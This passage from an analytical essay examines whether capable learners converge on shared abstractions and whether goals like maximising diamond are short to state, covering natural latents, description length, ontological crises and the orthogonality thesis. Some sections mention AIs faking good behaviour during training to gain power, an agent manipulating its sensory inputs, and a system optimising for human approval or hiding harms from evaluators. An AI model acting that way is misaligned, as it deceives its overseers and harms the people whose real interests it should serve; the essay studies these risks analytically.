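3. But these two quantities are always equal. Two quantities can be both independent and equal only if they can't vary at all.
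4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about it from *X*₂. He could equally use *X*₂. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might have, she must be able to recover her latent from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

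In the approximate version, Bob's latent leaves some uncertainty about Alice's. The theorem limits this uncertainty, measured in bits:

*H*(Λ_*A* | Λ_*B*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here *H*(Λ_*A* | Λ_*B*) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. The mediation error ε_med is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once Bob's latent is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part.

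This result covers more kinds of learner than the theorems about language models' last layers, because it assumes nothing about how either agent computes its predictions. Its conclusion is also weaker, because it shows only that Bob can calculate Alice's latent from his own, not that he ever has. For example, if his latent is a complete record of every molecule in *X*₁, it determines the temperature, but his model may have no part that represents temperature.

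The theorem also doesn't divide the information into separate concepts. If the natural latent of a gear is its rotation speed and temperature (ω, *T*), expressed as plain numbers, then the pair (ω + *T*, ω − *T*) meets both conditions equally well. So the theorem doesn't establish the claim that abstractions are discrete, which step 2 of the argument about goals relies on.

### A coin of unknown bias

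In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches because each flip depends only on the bias.

Suppose Alice's latent is whether the first batch has a majority of heads. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the bias is close to one half. Averaged over all possible biases, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. If Bob's latent is the bias, the theorem guarantees that he has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about hers, and he actually has about 0.04.

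The batches have more in common than which side has the majority. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 as well, not 600. In all, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The bias itself is the natural choice for a latent, but 1,000 flips give only a limited-precision estimate of it, so Alice has to round it. The table gives approximate errors for different amounts of rounding.

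| What Alice's latent records about the bias | Information the batches still share (mediation error) | Uncertainty after one batch (redundancy error) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is above one half | 2.9 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Which tenth of the range it is in | 1.0 bit | 0.3 bits |
| Which hundredth of the range it is in | almost 0 | 2.3 bits |

Rounding the bias more finely explains more of the connection between the batches but makes the latent harder to recover. Recording only which tenth of its range the bias falls in is a reasonable compromise. Specifying the tenth takes 3.3 bits, and any agent whose latent fully explains the connection between the batches can work it out with at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty. In this sense, the bias is approximately natural.

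Now suppose that each batch is a single flip. The bias still mediates exactly, but redundancy fails. If the flip is heads, the probability that the bias is above one half is only 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it is. The theorem's limit is then 1.6 bits, which guarantees nothing because there was only one bit of uncertainty before the flip.

Bob can use the result of the first flip as his latent and predict that the second will match it with probability 2/3, which is the best prediction anyone can make from one flip. His predictions agree with Alice's, but he cannot recover her idea of a coin that favours heads.

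A concept also fails redundancy if it includes details that appear in only one place, and another learner may then be unable to reconstruct it. Suppose Alice defines her latent as the bias together with the result of the seventeenth flip. Her latent still mediates, but Bob may keep only the bias, and he can't recover the result of that flip from the bias alone.

### When the predictions only nearly agree

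The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two parts. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell found that this assumption matters a great deal. They imagine a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

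The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by the whole million bits. Alice's latent is the message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Each latent meets the conditions almost perfectly under its owner's beliefs.

Readers of the post objected that Alice and Bob disagree about something basic, and that 50 bits is a lot of evidence to need before changing one's mind. They doubted that two learners trained on similar data would differ in this way. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If each agent builds its latent by resampling each variable from its probable values given the others, the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. The pair later proved a general limit for latents built this way, but it gets worse as the number of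 variables grows, and they call it mediocre.

### The gap between the theorems and the hypothesis

By 2023, Wentworth had published several earlier theorems about abstraction. The review of his programme that separated the different meanings of convergence also examined how well those theorems supported the hypothesis. The reviewers found most of the programme's claims plausible but thought the evidence came mainly from intuition and examples.

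They pointed out that the results concern information, not how a learner encodes it. A cryptographic function can scramble a message so that the result still determines the original, but nobody can recover it in a reasonable time. Two learners could therefore have the same information about diamond while one had no practical way to use it. Wentworth agreed entirely and said encoding had become his main research topic. The 2025 theorem is still about information alone, so it puts no limit on how long or slow Bob's translation might be.

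The definitions also depend on how an observer divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position, *X*₁ or *X*₂, reveals the side. A physicist could instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences act locally, which gives learners a strong reason to treat nearby things as units and not to mix variables from distant places. The reviewers doubted that this was enough, since physicists use centres of mass all the time.

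The early theorems were also limited because they described what happens at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would wipe out any trace of it in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too. The 2025 theorem improves on this because it applies to two parts at any distance and has explicit error bounds.

Wentworth had also written that it was "basically proven" that information at a distance has few dimensions. The reviewers objected that none of the theorems showed this, and he conceded that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his experience of physics that few quantities are conserved over long distances, which may not be true in general.

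The reviewers' other main complaint was that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and that it was too early to aim for results that would convince sceptics. This may be a sensible way to develop a theory, but it gives others little reason to believe the empirical part.

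### Do goals and senses decide which abstractions a learner uses?

Other critics argue that learners share abstractions mostly because the learners themselves are similar. One describes a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black or white squares. System A scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. System B scores points for making the outer edge white and the inner 4 × 4 block black. Even if they have identical senses and computing power, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "edge" and "middle". Giving one system a black-and-white camera, or enough memory to handle every square separately, could also change its concepts. The critic argues that the hypothesis is close to trivial if it holds only for learners with similar senses, limits and goals.

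The example is less damaging if both systems play on the same board, because each has to predict what the other will do. To predict the other, A has a reason to learn about the edge and the middle, and B about the two halves. Wentworth replies that narrow learners may well use different parts of the common stock of abstractions, but that the hypothesis still makes a real prediction about them because it requires the stock to be discrete.

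He gives a similar answer about goals that seem to have nothing to do with temperature or pressure. Suppose an agent cares only about where one particular gas molecule will be in an hour. Chaos makes the molecule's path unpredictable without extraordinarily precise measurements, so the agent's best prediction still depends on the gas's temperature, pressure and volume.

In the same discussion, Wentworth accepted that the answer depends on what the agent can observe. An agent able to measure every molecule precisely enough would find other variables useful. He expects the differences to shrink as agents become more capable, because they can build instruments that extend their senses, as people built thermal cameras. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly this happens. The critic suggests a more precise version of the hypothesis, which would be testable, in which a small change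 to a learner's goal changes its abstractions only slightly.

### Does the gas example depend on the observer?

In April 2026, a critic trained in physics argued that even the temperature of a gas depends on the observer's choices. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists group its possible microscopic states into cells, and the classical laws of motion don't fix the size of those cells. If physicists track the exact probabilities instead, entropy never rises. On this view, the familiar large-scale description comes partly from the level of detail people choose.

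The objection is right that the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on what the parts are. But in a gas, the exact choice of parts often matters very little. An estimate of temperature from the speeds of *N* molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3*N*)). With ten molecules, the error is 26%, so redundancy fails. A cube of ordinary air a thirtieth of a millimetre wide contains about 10¹² molecules, and the error is less than one part in a million. Observers could choose chunks of any size from that cube up to the whole container and recover almost the same temperature.

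The critic also notes that molecules and light can both have a temperature, despite their very different microscopic structures. This is less of a problem for natural latents, because the conditions require only that different parts of a system reveal the same value, whatever the system is made of.

The most general form of the objection concerns how scientific theories fit together. Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can explain why a concept from an old theory survives in a new one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had a similar ambition, held that one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's, given "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. Even standard examples don't quite fit this account, since Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory acceleration increases slightly as a body approaches the Earth.

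Such mismatches are sometimes more than small errors. Ray optics predicts infinitely bright light where rays focus, while real light forms intricate fringes there. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining the fringes takes concepts from both ray and wave optics. The critic concludes that physics may be a patchwork of descriptions for different scales, and that learners working at different scales may not converge on one set of concepts.

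Galileo's case isn't a serious problem for a theory that allows approximation, since gravitational acceleration changes by only about 0.03% for each kilometre of height. The patchwork challenges the platonic hypothesis, which predicts a single model of reality, more than it challenges Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which covers only learners that make the same predictions about the same things. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that models only the motion of galaxies, which might have no concept of diamond.

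### Natural latents in trained networks

The theorem's result is strong if two learners meet its premises. For example, whether a crystal is diamond might be close to a natural latent for two distant pieces of it, because either piece reveals the fact, and the fact explains much of what the pieces have in common. Any learner whose latents fully account for what the pieces have in common could then recover the fact, even if it had a non-human design and had never encountered a human word. This is what step 3 needs, as far as information is concerned.

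No published experiment seems to have tested directly for natural latents in a trained network. Wentworth reported simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, but these checks concerned information at a distance, not redundancy. A direct test would start with a variable in one network and two separate parts of the world, such as the two pieces of crystal. Researchers would check that either part is enough to recover the variable, and that the parts share almost no information once it is known. Then they would look for the variable in a second network. The first check is fairly easy, but measuring the information shared by two complicated parts is hard.

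Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice. But networks can have similar representations without meeting the premises. Separately trained models rarely make identical predictions, and a vision model and a language model don't even predict the same observations. Researchers have also chosen shared features because they recur across networks, without checking whether those features can be inferred from distant parts of the world.

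Mediation poses a different problem, because a network can satisfy it too easily. A Transformer's activations for a whole text often retain nearly everything in the text. Given those activations, the first half of the text reveals almost nothing new about the second, so the activations mediate between the halves. But this network is like Bob when he keeps a complete record of *X*₁, and the theorem guarantees only that someone could calculate the concept from the record. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to store the natural latent instead, since it is the smallest variable that mediates. They offer this as an intuition, and it is the claim that most needs confirmation from experiments on networks.

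## From a shared concept to a short goal

Step 4 of the argument was that a goal built from natural abstractions has a short description relative to any capable learner's model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't prove this, because it puts no limit on the length of the translation between two learners' concepts. We have to count the bits to find out when the description is short.

### The invariance theorem

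The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Let *K_U*(*x*) and *K_V*(*x*) be the lengths of the shortest programs for *x* in two general-purpose languages, *U* and *V*. A programmer can write an interpreter for *V* in *U*, which is a program of some fixed length *c*. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest *V* program for *x* gives a *U* program for *x*, so

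*K_U*(*x*) ≤ *K_V*(*x*) + *c*

The same reasoning works in reverse, so for any *x* the two lengths differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem.

The theorem guarantees that a goal that is short in one language is at most a constant longer in another, but this doesn't prove step 4, because the constant can exceed the goal's whole length. If a goal takes 500 bits in *V* and the interpreter takes 10 million, the goal could take up to 10,000,500 bits in *U*. Someone could also design a language in which the one-bit program "0" means "count the grains of sand on Boracay". An interpreter for that language has to contain the whole goal, so the theorem still holds, but we can't use it to tell which goals are short. As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability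 is relative to a probability distribution.

This problem also arises in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the choice of language affects the predictions only when the sequence of data is short. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that this is not true of any computable approximation to the method. Even if it were, it would not help with goals, because a goal is a single item and often a short one.

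The treatise also suggests starting from shared knowledge, a remedy that does apply to goals. The more relevant knowledge both languages begin with, the less the choice between them matters. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop a similar idea in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it from a given "information vantage point". Someone who has never come across *Hamlet* needs a long string to specify its text. Someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

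For a learner, the vantage point is its model of the world. If two learners have models *M_A* and *M_B*, then, ignoring a few bits of bookkeeping,

*L*(*g* | *M_B*) ≤ *L*(*g* | *M_A*) + *L*(*T* | *M_B*)

where *T* defines, in B's terms, the concepts of A's that the goal uses. The added term no longer has to cover a whole language. If B already has the same concepts, *T* is just a few pointers, and if B doesn't, *T* has to build them from whatever B does have. Convergence matters to step 4 because it would keep *T* short for every capable learner.

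### Counting the bits

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth considers how hard it would be to learn the word "apple" with no prior idea of what counts as a concept. A classifier answers yes or no for every possible image. If an image takes a million bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, so specifying one arbitrary classifier takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits, one for each image.

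Suppose a learner's concepts form a dictionary of 131,072 features, the size Paulo and Belrose used for Llama 3 8B, and one feature tracks the amount of diamond. Naming that feature takes 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Two more bits can specify whether to increase, reduce or maintain that amount, so the whole goal takes 19 bits.

The goal is this short only because the dictionary already exists. The table shows how much information it takes to specify various things for networks whose layers have 4,096 neurons, at 16 bits per number. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real system.

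| What someone has to specify | What is already available | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's place in the dictionary | The network and its dictionary | 17 |
| One direction in activation space | The network | 65,536 |
| An affine map from one network's space to another's | Both networks | about 270 million |
| The whole dictionary of directions | The network | about 8.6 billion |

The affine map has 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million, which is about 4,000 times as many numbers as it takes to send the direction for a single concept. Sending the map takes fewer numbers than sending the directions themselves only if someone wants to translate more than about 4,000 concepts.

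Instead of writing the map out number by number, anyone who has both networks can find it with a short program, such as a least-squares fit to both networks' activations on the same texts. Dar's method doesn't need the paired texts if the two spaces are similar enough in shape. A program like this might take tens of thousands of bits, and it can replace 270 million because the networks are similar. However, it recovers only the concepts that the map preserves, and a map can match nearly every text correctly while losing the difference between diamond and cut glass.

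The dictionary can also vary, since another autoencoder might split diamond into three features. Naming all three would still take only 51 bits, but specifying how to combine them when they conflict could take far more.

### A goal in the learner's own terms

Whether the goal of maximising diamond is short in a learner's own terms is a different question from whether people can identify or specify that goal from outside.

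A goal about diamonds is short in a learner's own terms as long as the learner's model contains diamond as a single usable variable. No other learner has to share the concept, and nobody has to be able to translate it. AlphaZero, for example, had chess concepts that grandmasters lacked. The goal of reaching positions that fit one of those concepts would have been short in AlphaZero's terms before any person could have put it into words.

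Specifying the goal from outside does require a translator, or some substitute such as a set of examples. A company that wants to check whether its system is maximising diamond has to find the right variable in the system's model, and it needs the 65,536 bits or the fitting program to do that.

But the argument is about any capable learner, and finding a concept of diamond in one network shows only that the goal is short to state for that network. Extending the conclusion to all capable learners requires showing that they all have the concept or can easily build it. The general claim therefore depends on convergence, though a goal can be short for one learner without it.

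### When two concepts nearly match

Separately trained learners rarely agree exactly. Suppose that people's concept of diamond and a learner's concept give different answers for 1% of a million objects. One way to convert the learner's concept into the human one is to list the exceptions. With *n* objects and a share *p* of exceptions, the list takes about *nH*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

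If the concepts differ on 1% of the objects (*p* = 0.01), *H*(*p*) is about 0.081, so the list takes about 81,000 bits, more than 4,000 times the length of the 19-bit goal. If they differ on only 0.01%, the list still takes about 1,500 bits. The natural latent theorem limits the uncertainty about one case at a time, and 0.08 bits per case adds up to 80,000 bits over a million independent cases.

Listing the exceptions one by one is the worst case, because exceptions often follow a rule. Lonsdaleite is a rare mineral in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others, as in diamond, but the layers stack differently. If the learner's concept includes lonsdaleite and the human one doesn't, and the learner can tell the two minerals apart, "diamond except lonsdaleite" takes one more pointer, or about 17 bits. The length of the goal depends more on whether the learner has a concept that covers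 the exceptions than on how many there are.

Correcting the known exceptions may not be enough if a system optimises hard, because the system creates new cases and doesn't choose them at random. Arbital's measure of diamond, which depends only on the bonds between atoms, also counts lonsdaleite as diamond. People hardly ever confuse the two minerals because lonsdaleite is so scarce. But if lonsdaleite were slightly easier to make, a system maximising Arbital's measure would make only lonsdaleite, even if someone wanted ordinary diamond. Two concepts can agree on all but one in a million natural objects and still disagree on almost everything an optimiser produces. The coarse agreement between vision models and language models offers little protection against this.

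This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a system a particular goal, but it weakens the claim that inhuman goals can be short in a learner's own terms much less. If a system's concept of diamond is slightly odd and it fills the universe with lonsdaleite as a result, its goal is still inhuman and just as short.

### When the world-model changes

A concept can also shift within a single learner. An agent may define its goal in terms of the objects in its model, then replace that model with a better one that lacks those objects. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its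 goal may no longer make sense. An agent with a goal about diamond could face the same problem if it treated carbon atoms as basic and then adopted a model containing only electrons and quarks.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. He looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. He scores a pair of maps by adding up the KL divergences between each model's direct predictions and its predictions by way of the other, for both the effects of actions and the agent's observations. The agent then values each new state as much as it valued the old state that φ assigns to it.

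He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and assigned the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. This preserved the agent's goal, because the right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0.

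The right end is an easy case because it produces the same observation in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same φ would have given the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Those values seem reasonable, but they would have made the goal less definite. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

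Natural abstractions should make these crises less severe. Physicists didn't stop using temperature when they adopted quantum mechanics, because separate parts of a warm object still give the same value. If the new model makes almost the same predictions about the same parts of the world, a natural concept in the old model should be recoverable from the new one. But agents usually change models because the old predictions were wrong, and no theorem shows that an agent would transfer its goal to the recovered concept. It could instead attach the goal to another variable that had matched the old one in its experience.

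An agent whose goal concerned only its sensory inputs would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the inputs are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

### What the pointer points to

A goal can be short and still not refer to anything. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Someone who believes in ghosts can state this goal easily, but if there are no ghosts, nothing would count as achieving it. People's values generally depend on variables in their models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than on raw sensory data or the positions of every particle. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

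Wentworth thinks the pointers problem is solvable for at least some concepts. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees are a recurring pattern and that examining one tree gives information about others. The same is true of diamond but not of ghosts. Natural abstractions would therefore help with the problem, but only for goals that refer to them.

Another part of the problem is that people care about the actual state of the world, not just their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people mainly want such killings kept out of the news.

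A learner that tracks the amount of diamond may also represent the readings of its diamond detectors, and 17 bits would be enough to specify either variable. Counting bits therefore gives no reason to expect a goal about diamond rather than one about detectors.

### Having a concept without pursuing it

A language model needs concepts of arson and money laundering to predict crime reports, but that doesn't mean it pursues either. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what it would take to turn a concept into a goal. He discusses a picture, which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which a system has a "goal slot" containing a pointer to some part of its world-model. Pursuing the concept then takes little more than an instruction to "go for that".

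Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on this picture. In people, values, habits and skills are mixed together. He imagines two workers on a factory farm: Bob, who loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred, who enjoys the work. Bob has a good reason to do the job well, but his compassion will probably make him worse at it. If values, habits and skills are also mixed together in trained networks, giving a network a new goal could mean changing many habits and patterns of attention, which would take far more than 19 bits.

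The argument is limited because the 19 bits cover only a pointer that singles out diamond from among a learner's concepts, not the machinery the learner needs to plan and act. This omission matters less when comparing goals. If the same machinery can serve any goal, it adds the same number of bits for diamond as for honesty. In a messy system, that number might differ from one goal to another.

### Does training favour short goals?

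The length of a goal would matter a lot if training always produced the shortest one that fitted the data. Neural networks do seem to be biased towards simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that came from short expressions, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT models with random weights gave higher probability to simple sequences. Networks designed for images could find regularities even in tables of data, such as records of airline delays, when the researchers rearranged them as pictures.

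A preference for simplicity is weaker than a search for the shortest description, though, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) provides the most direct link, for networks that apply the same block repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. Musat proves that the minimum total size of the weights such a network needs to compute a function *f*, suitably scaled, approaches *K*(*f*)/log₂ *K*(*f*) as functions become more complex, where *K*(*f*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours short programs. But the result applies only to the best possible solution, which ordinary training may never reach. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether deep networks minimise any precise notion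 of complexity, and if so, which.

The amount of data also affects the outcome. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the predictor *p* that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the predictor, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose one predictor is 1,000 bits longer than another but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shorter one wins up to 10,000 examples and the longer one wins after that.

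To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. The digits' colours were a simple but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were a complicated clue that became useful only after a network had memorised many of them. As the data increased, the networks changed which clues they relied on, in the order the formula predicts.

Length therefore decides between goals mainly when they lead to the same behaviour in training. The second term is then equal for all of them, so more of the same data can't separate them. If one goal leads to better performance in training, enough data can outweigh any fixed difference in length.

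A bias towards simplicity may also apply less strongly to goals than to predictions. Carlsmith notes that favouring simple patterns helps a learner make predictions because real patterns are often simple, but that unless there are objective moral truths, there is no "true goal" for a simple guess to match. He finds a different explanation for the bias more convincing, that a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters and leaves the rest free to improve performance.

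### Cheap pointers make most goals similarly simple

If pointing to a concept takes few bits, goals differ little in length. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Each could have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient system of pointers needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept instead of the one with the shortest pointer takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

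The concepts themselves may differ much more in length, but a capable model learns them anyway. A system needs a concept of honesty to understand people, whether or not it pursues honesty. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but he sees little reason why it should be harder to aim for once a system has learned both.

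This weakens both Bostrom's idea that simplicity favours paperclips over human values and the opposite idea that simplicity favours human-like goals in a network trained on human text. If nearly all one-concept goals are about equally short to state, simplicity gives little reason to expect any particular one.

How much an advantage a shorter goal has depends on how training responds to length. If training selected goals with probability proportional to 2^(−length), a goal that was ten bits shorter would be 1,024 times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume this rule. In a simple example, he supposes that each step of training could halve the range of remaining goals, so a ten-bit difference would amount to only ten steps out of perhaps a million. He also notes that a very strong preference for simplicity has an odd implication. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal,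 a system could end up with it even if hydrogen had never mattered in training.

### Are human values short too?

The argument uses diamond because it is a clear case, but human values are the more important case for AI safety. Many researchers believe in the complexity of value, the view that what people want has no short description because they care about many different things that don't reduce to one another. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of asking an AI how to make a material with unusual properties. The person also doesn't want the AI to cover the whole Earth in solar panels to power the process, but probably wouldn't think to mention it. He suggests the list of such unstated wants is endless.

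Even a finite list would be much longer than the diamond goal. If human values consisted of 1,000 separate wants, each with a 17-bit pointer and a 16-bit weight for its importance, stating them would take 33,000 bits. That is a tiny part of a large network's capacity, but under the 2^(−length) rule such a goal would be vastly less likely than a 19-bit goal.

This calculation assumes that the learner has to assemble human values from their parts. But representing what people want helps a learner predict what they do, so it might already represent human values, perhaps as a single variable. If it does, 17 bits are also enough to specify them, just as a short shelfmark can identify a long book. Wentworth has used "alignment by default" to describe the hopeful outcome in which a system trained on human data comes to pursue human values without any special technique, because those values are among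 its natural abstractions.

There is some support for this. Wentworth points out that people mostly care about high-level things, not quantum fields, so if those things are natural abstractions, there are far fewer things people's values could be about. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that although people care about much more than their behaviour can show, their values have a structure that could help an AI predict the rest from a limited sample. If many wants follow from a few others, the list of 1,000 could be much shorter.

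But human values might not be a natural abstraction, even if each thing people value is one. Perhaps any learner living among humans would form the concepts of health, freedom and beauty, but the trade-offs people make between them are an accident of human evolution and culture. Human values would then resemble the earlier mixture *a*ω + *bT*, in which rotation and temperature are natural but the weights *a* and *b* are arbitrary.

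Even if a learner has a concept of human values, training may lead it to use a similar concept instead. People often misreport what they like. Wentworth doubts, for instance, that many of the people who name kale salad as their favourite food are right. Suppose a system learns from a million human judgements, 1% of which are mistaken. By Marty and colleagues' formula, a predictor based on what people really value needs about 81,000 extra bits to account for the mistakes. A predictor based on what people will approve of can model the mistakes instead. If that takes fewer than 81,000 bits, the approval-based predictor needs fewer bits overall, and collecting more judgements of the same kind increases its advantage.

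Convergence on the same concepts could make alignment easier or leave it just as hard. If "what people value" is a single variable in a learner's model, a goal that refers to it can be as short as one that refers to diamond. If the nearest single variable is "what people approve of", the learner has a short goal that resembles human values but diverges from them when the system can influence people's approval.

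### What convergence adds to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. High intelligence is compatible with maximising diamond if even one highly intelligent agent could represent diamond and plan to increase it. The thesis could therefore be true even if every network had its own concepts and no translation between them were possible.

It also does not require short goals. The goal of maximising *a*ω + *bT*, with both weights specified to a million decimal places, takes about 6.6 million bits to state, because each decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. That is less than a megabyte, far less than Armstrong's five planets' worth of material.

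Convergence on human concepts wouldn't count against the thesis either. A learner with exactly the concepts of an educated person would have concepts of diamonds, paperclips and grains of sand, and could pursue any of these things at the expense of everything else. People have all the concepts needed for the diamond goal, but hardly anyone adopts it.

Even if training rarely produces long goals, convergence suggests that it could still produce inhuman ones, since many of those are short for any capable learner. Convergence could also help people recognise such a goal in a system they didn't design. But it doesn't make the diamond goal likely. With 131,072 features and three things to do with each, there are nearly 400,000 goals of the same length, and only what happens in training can favour one over the rest.
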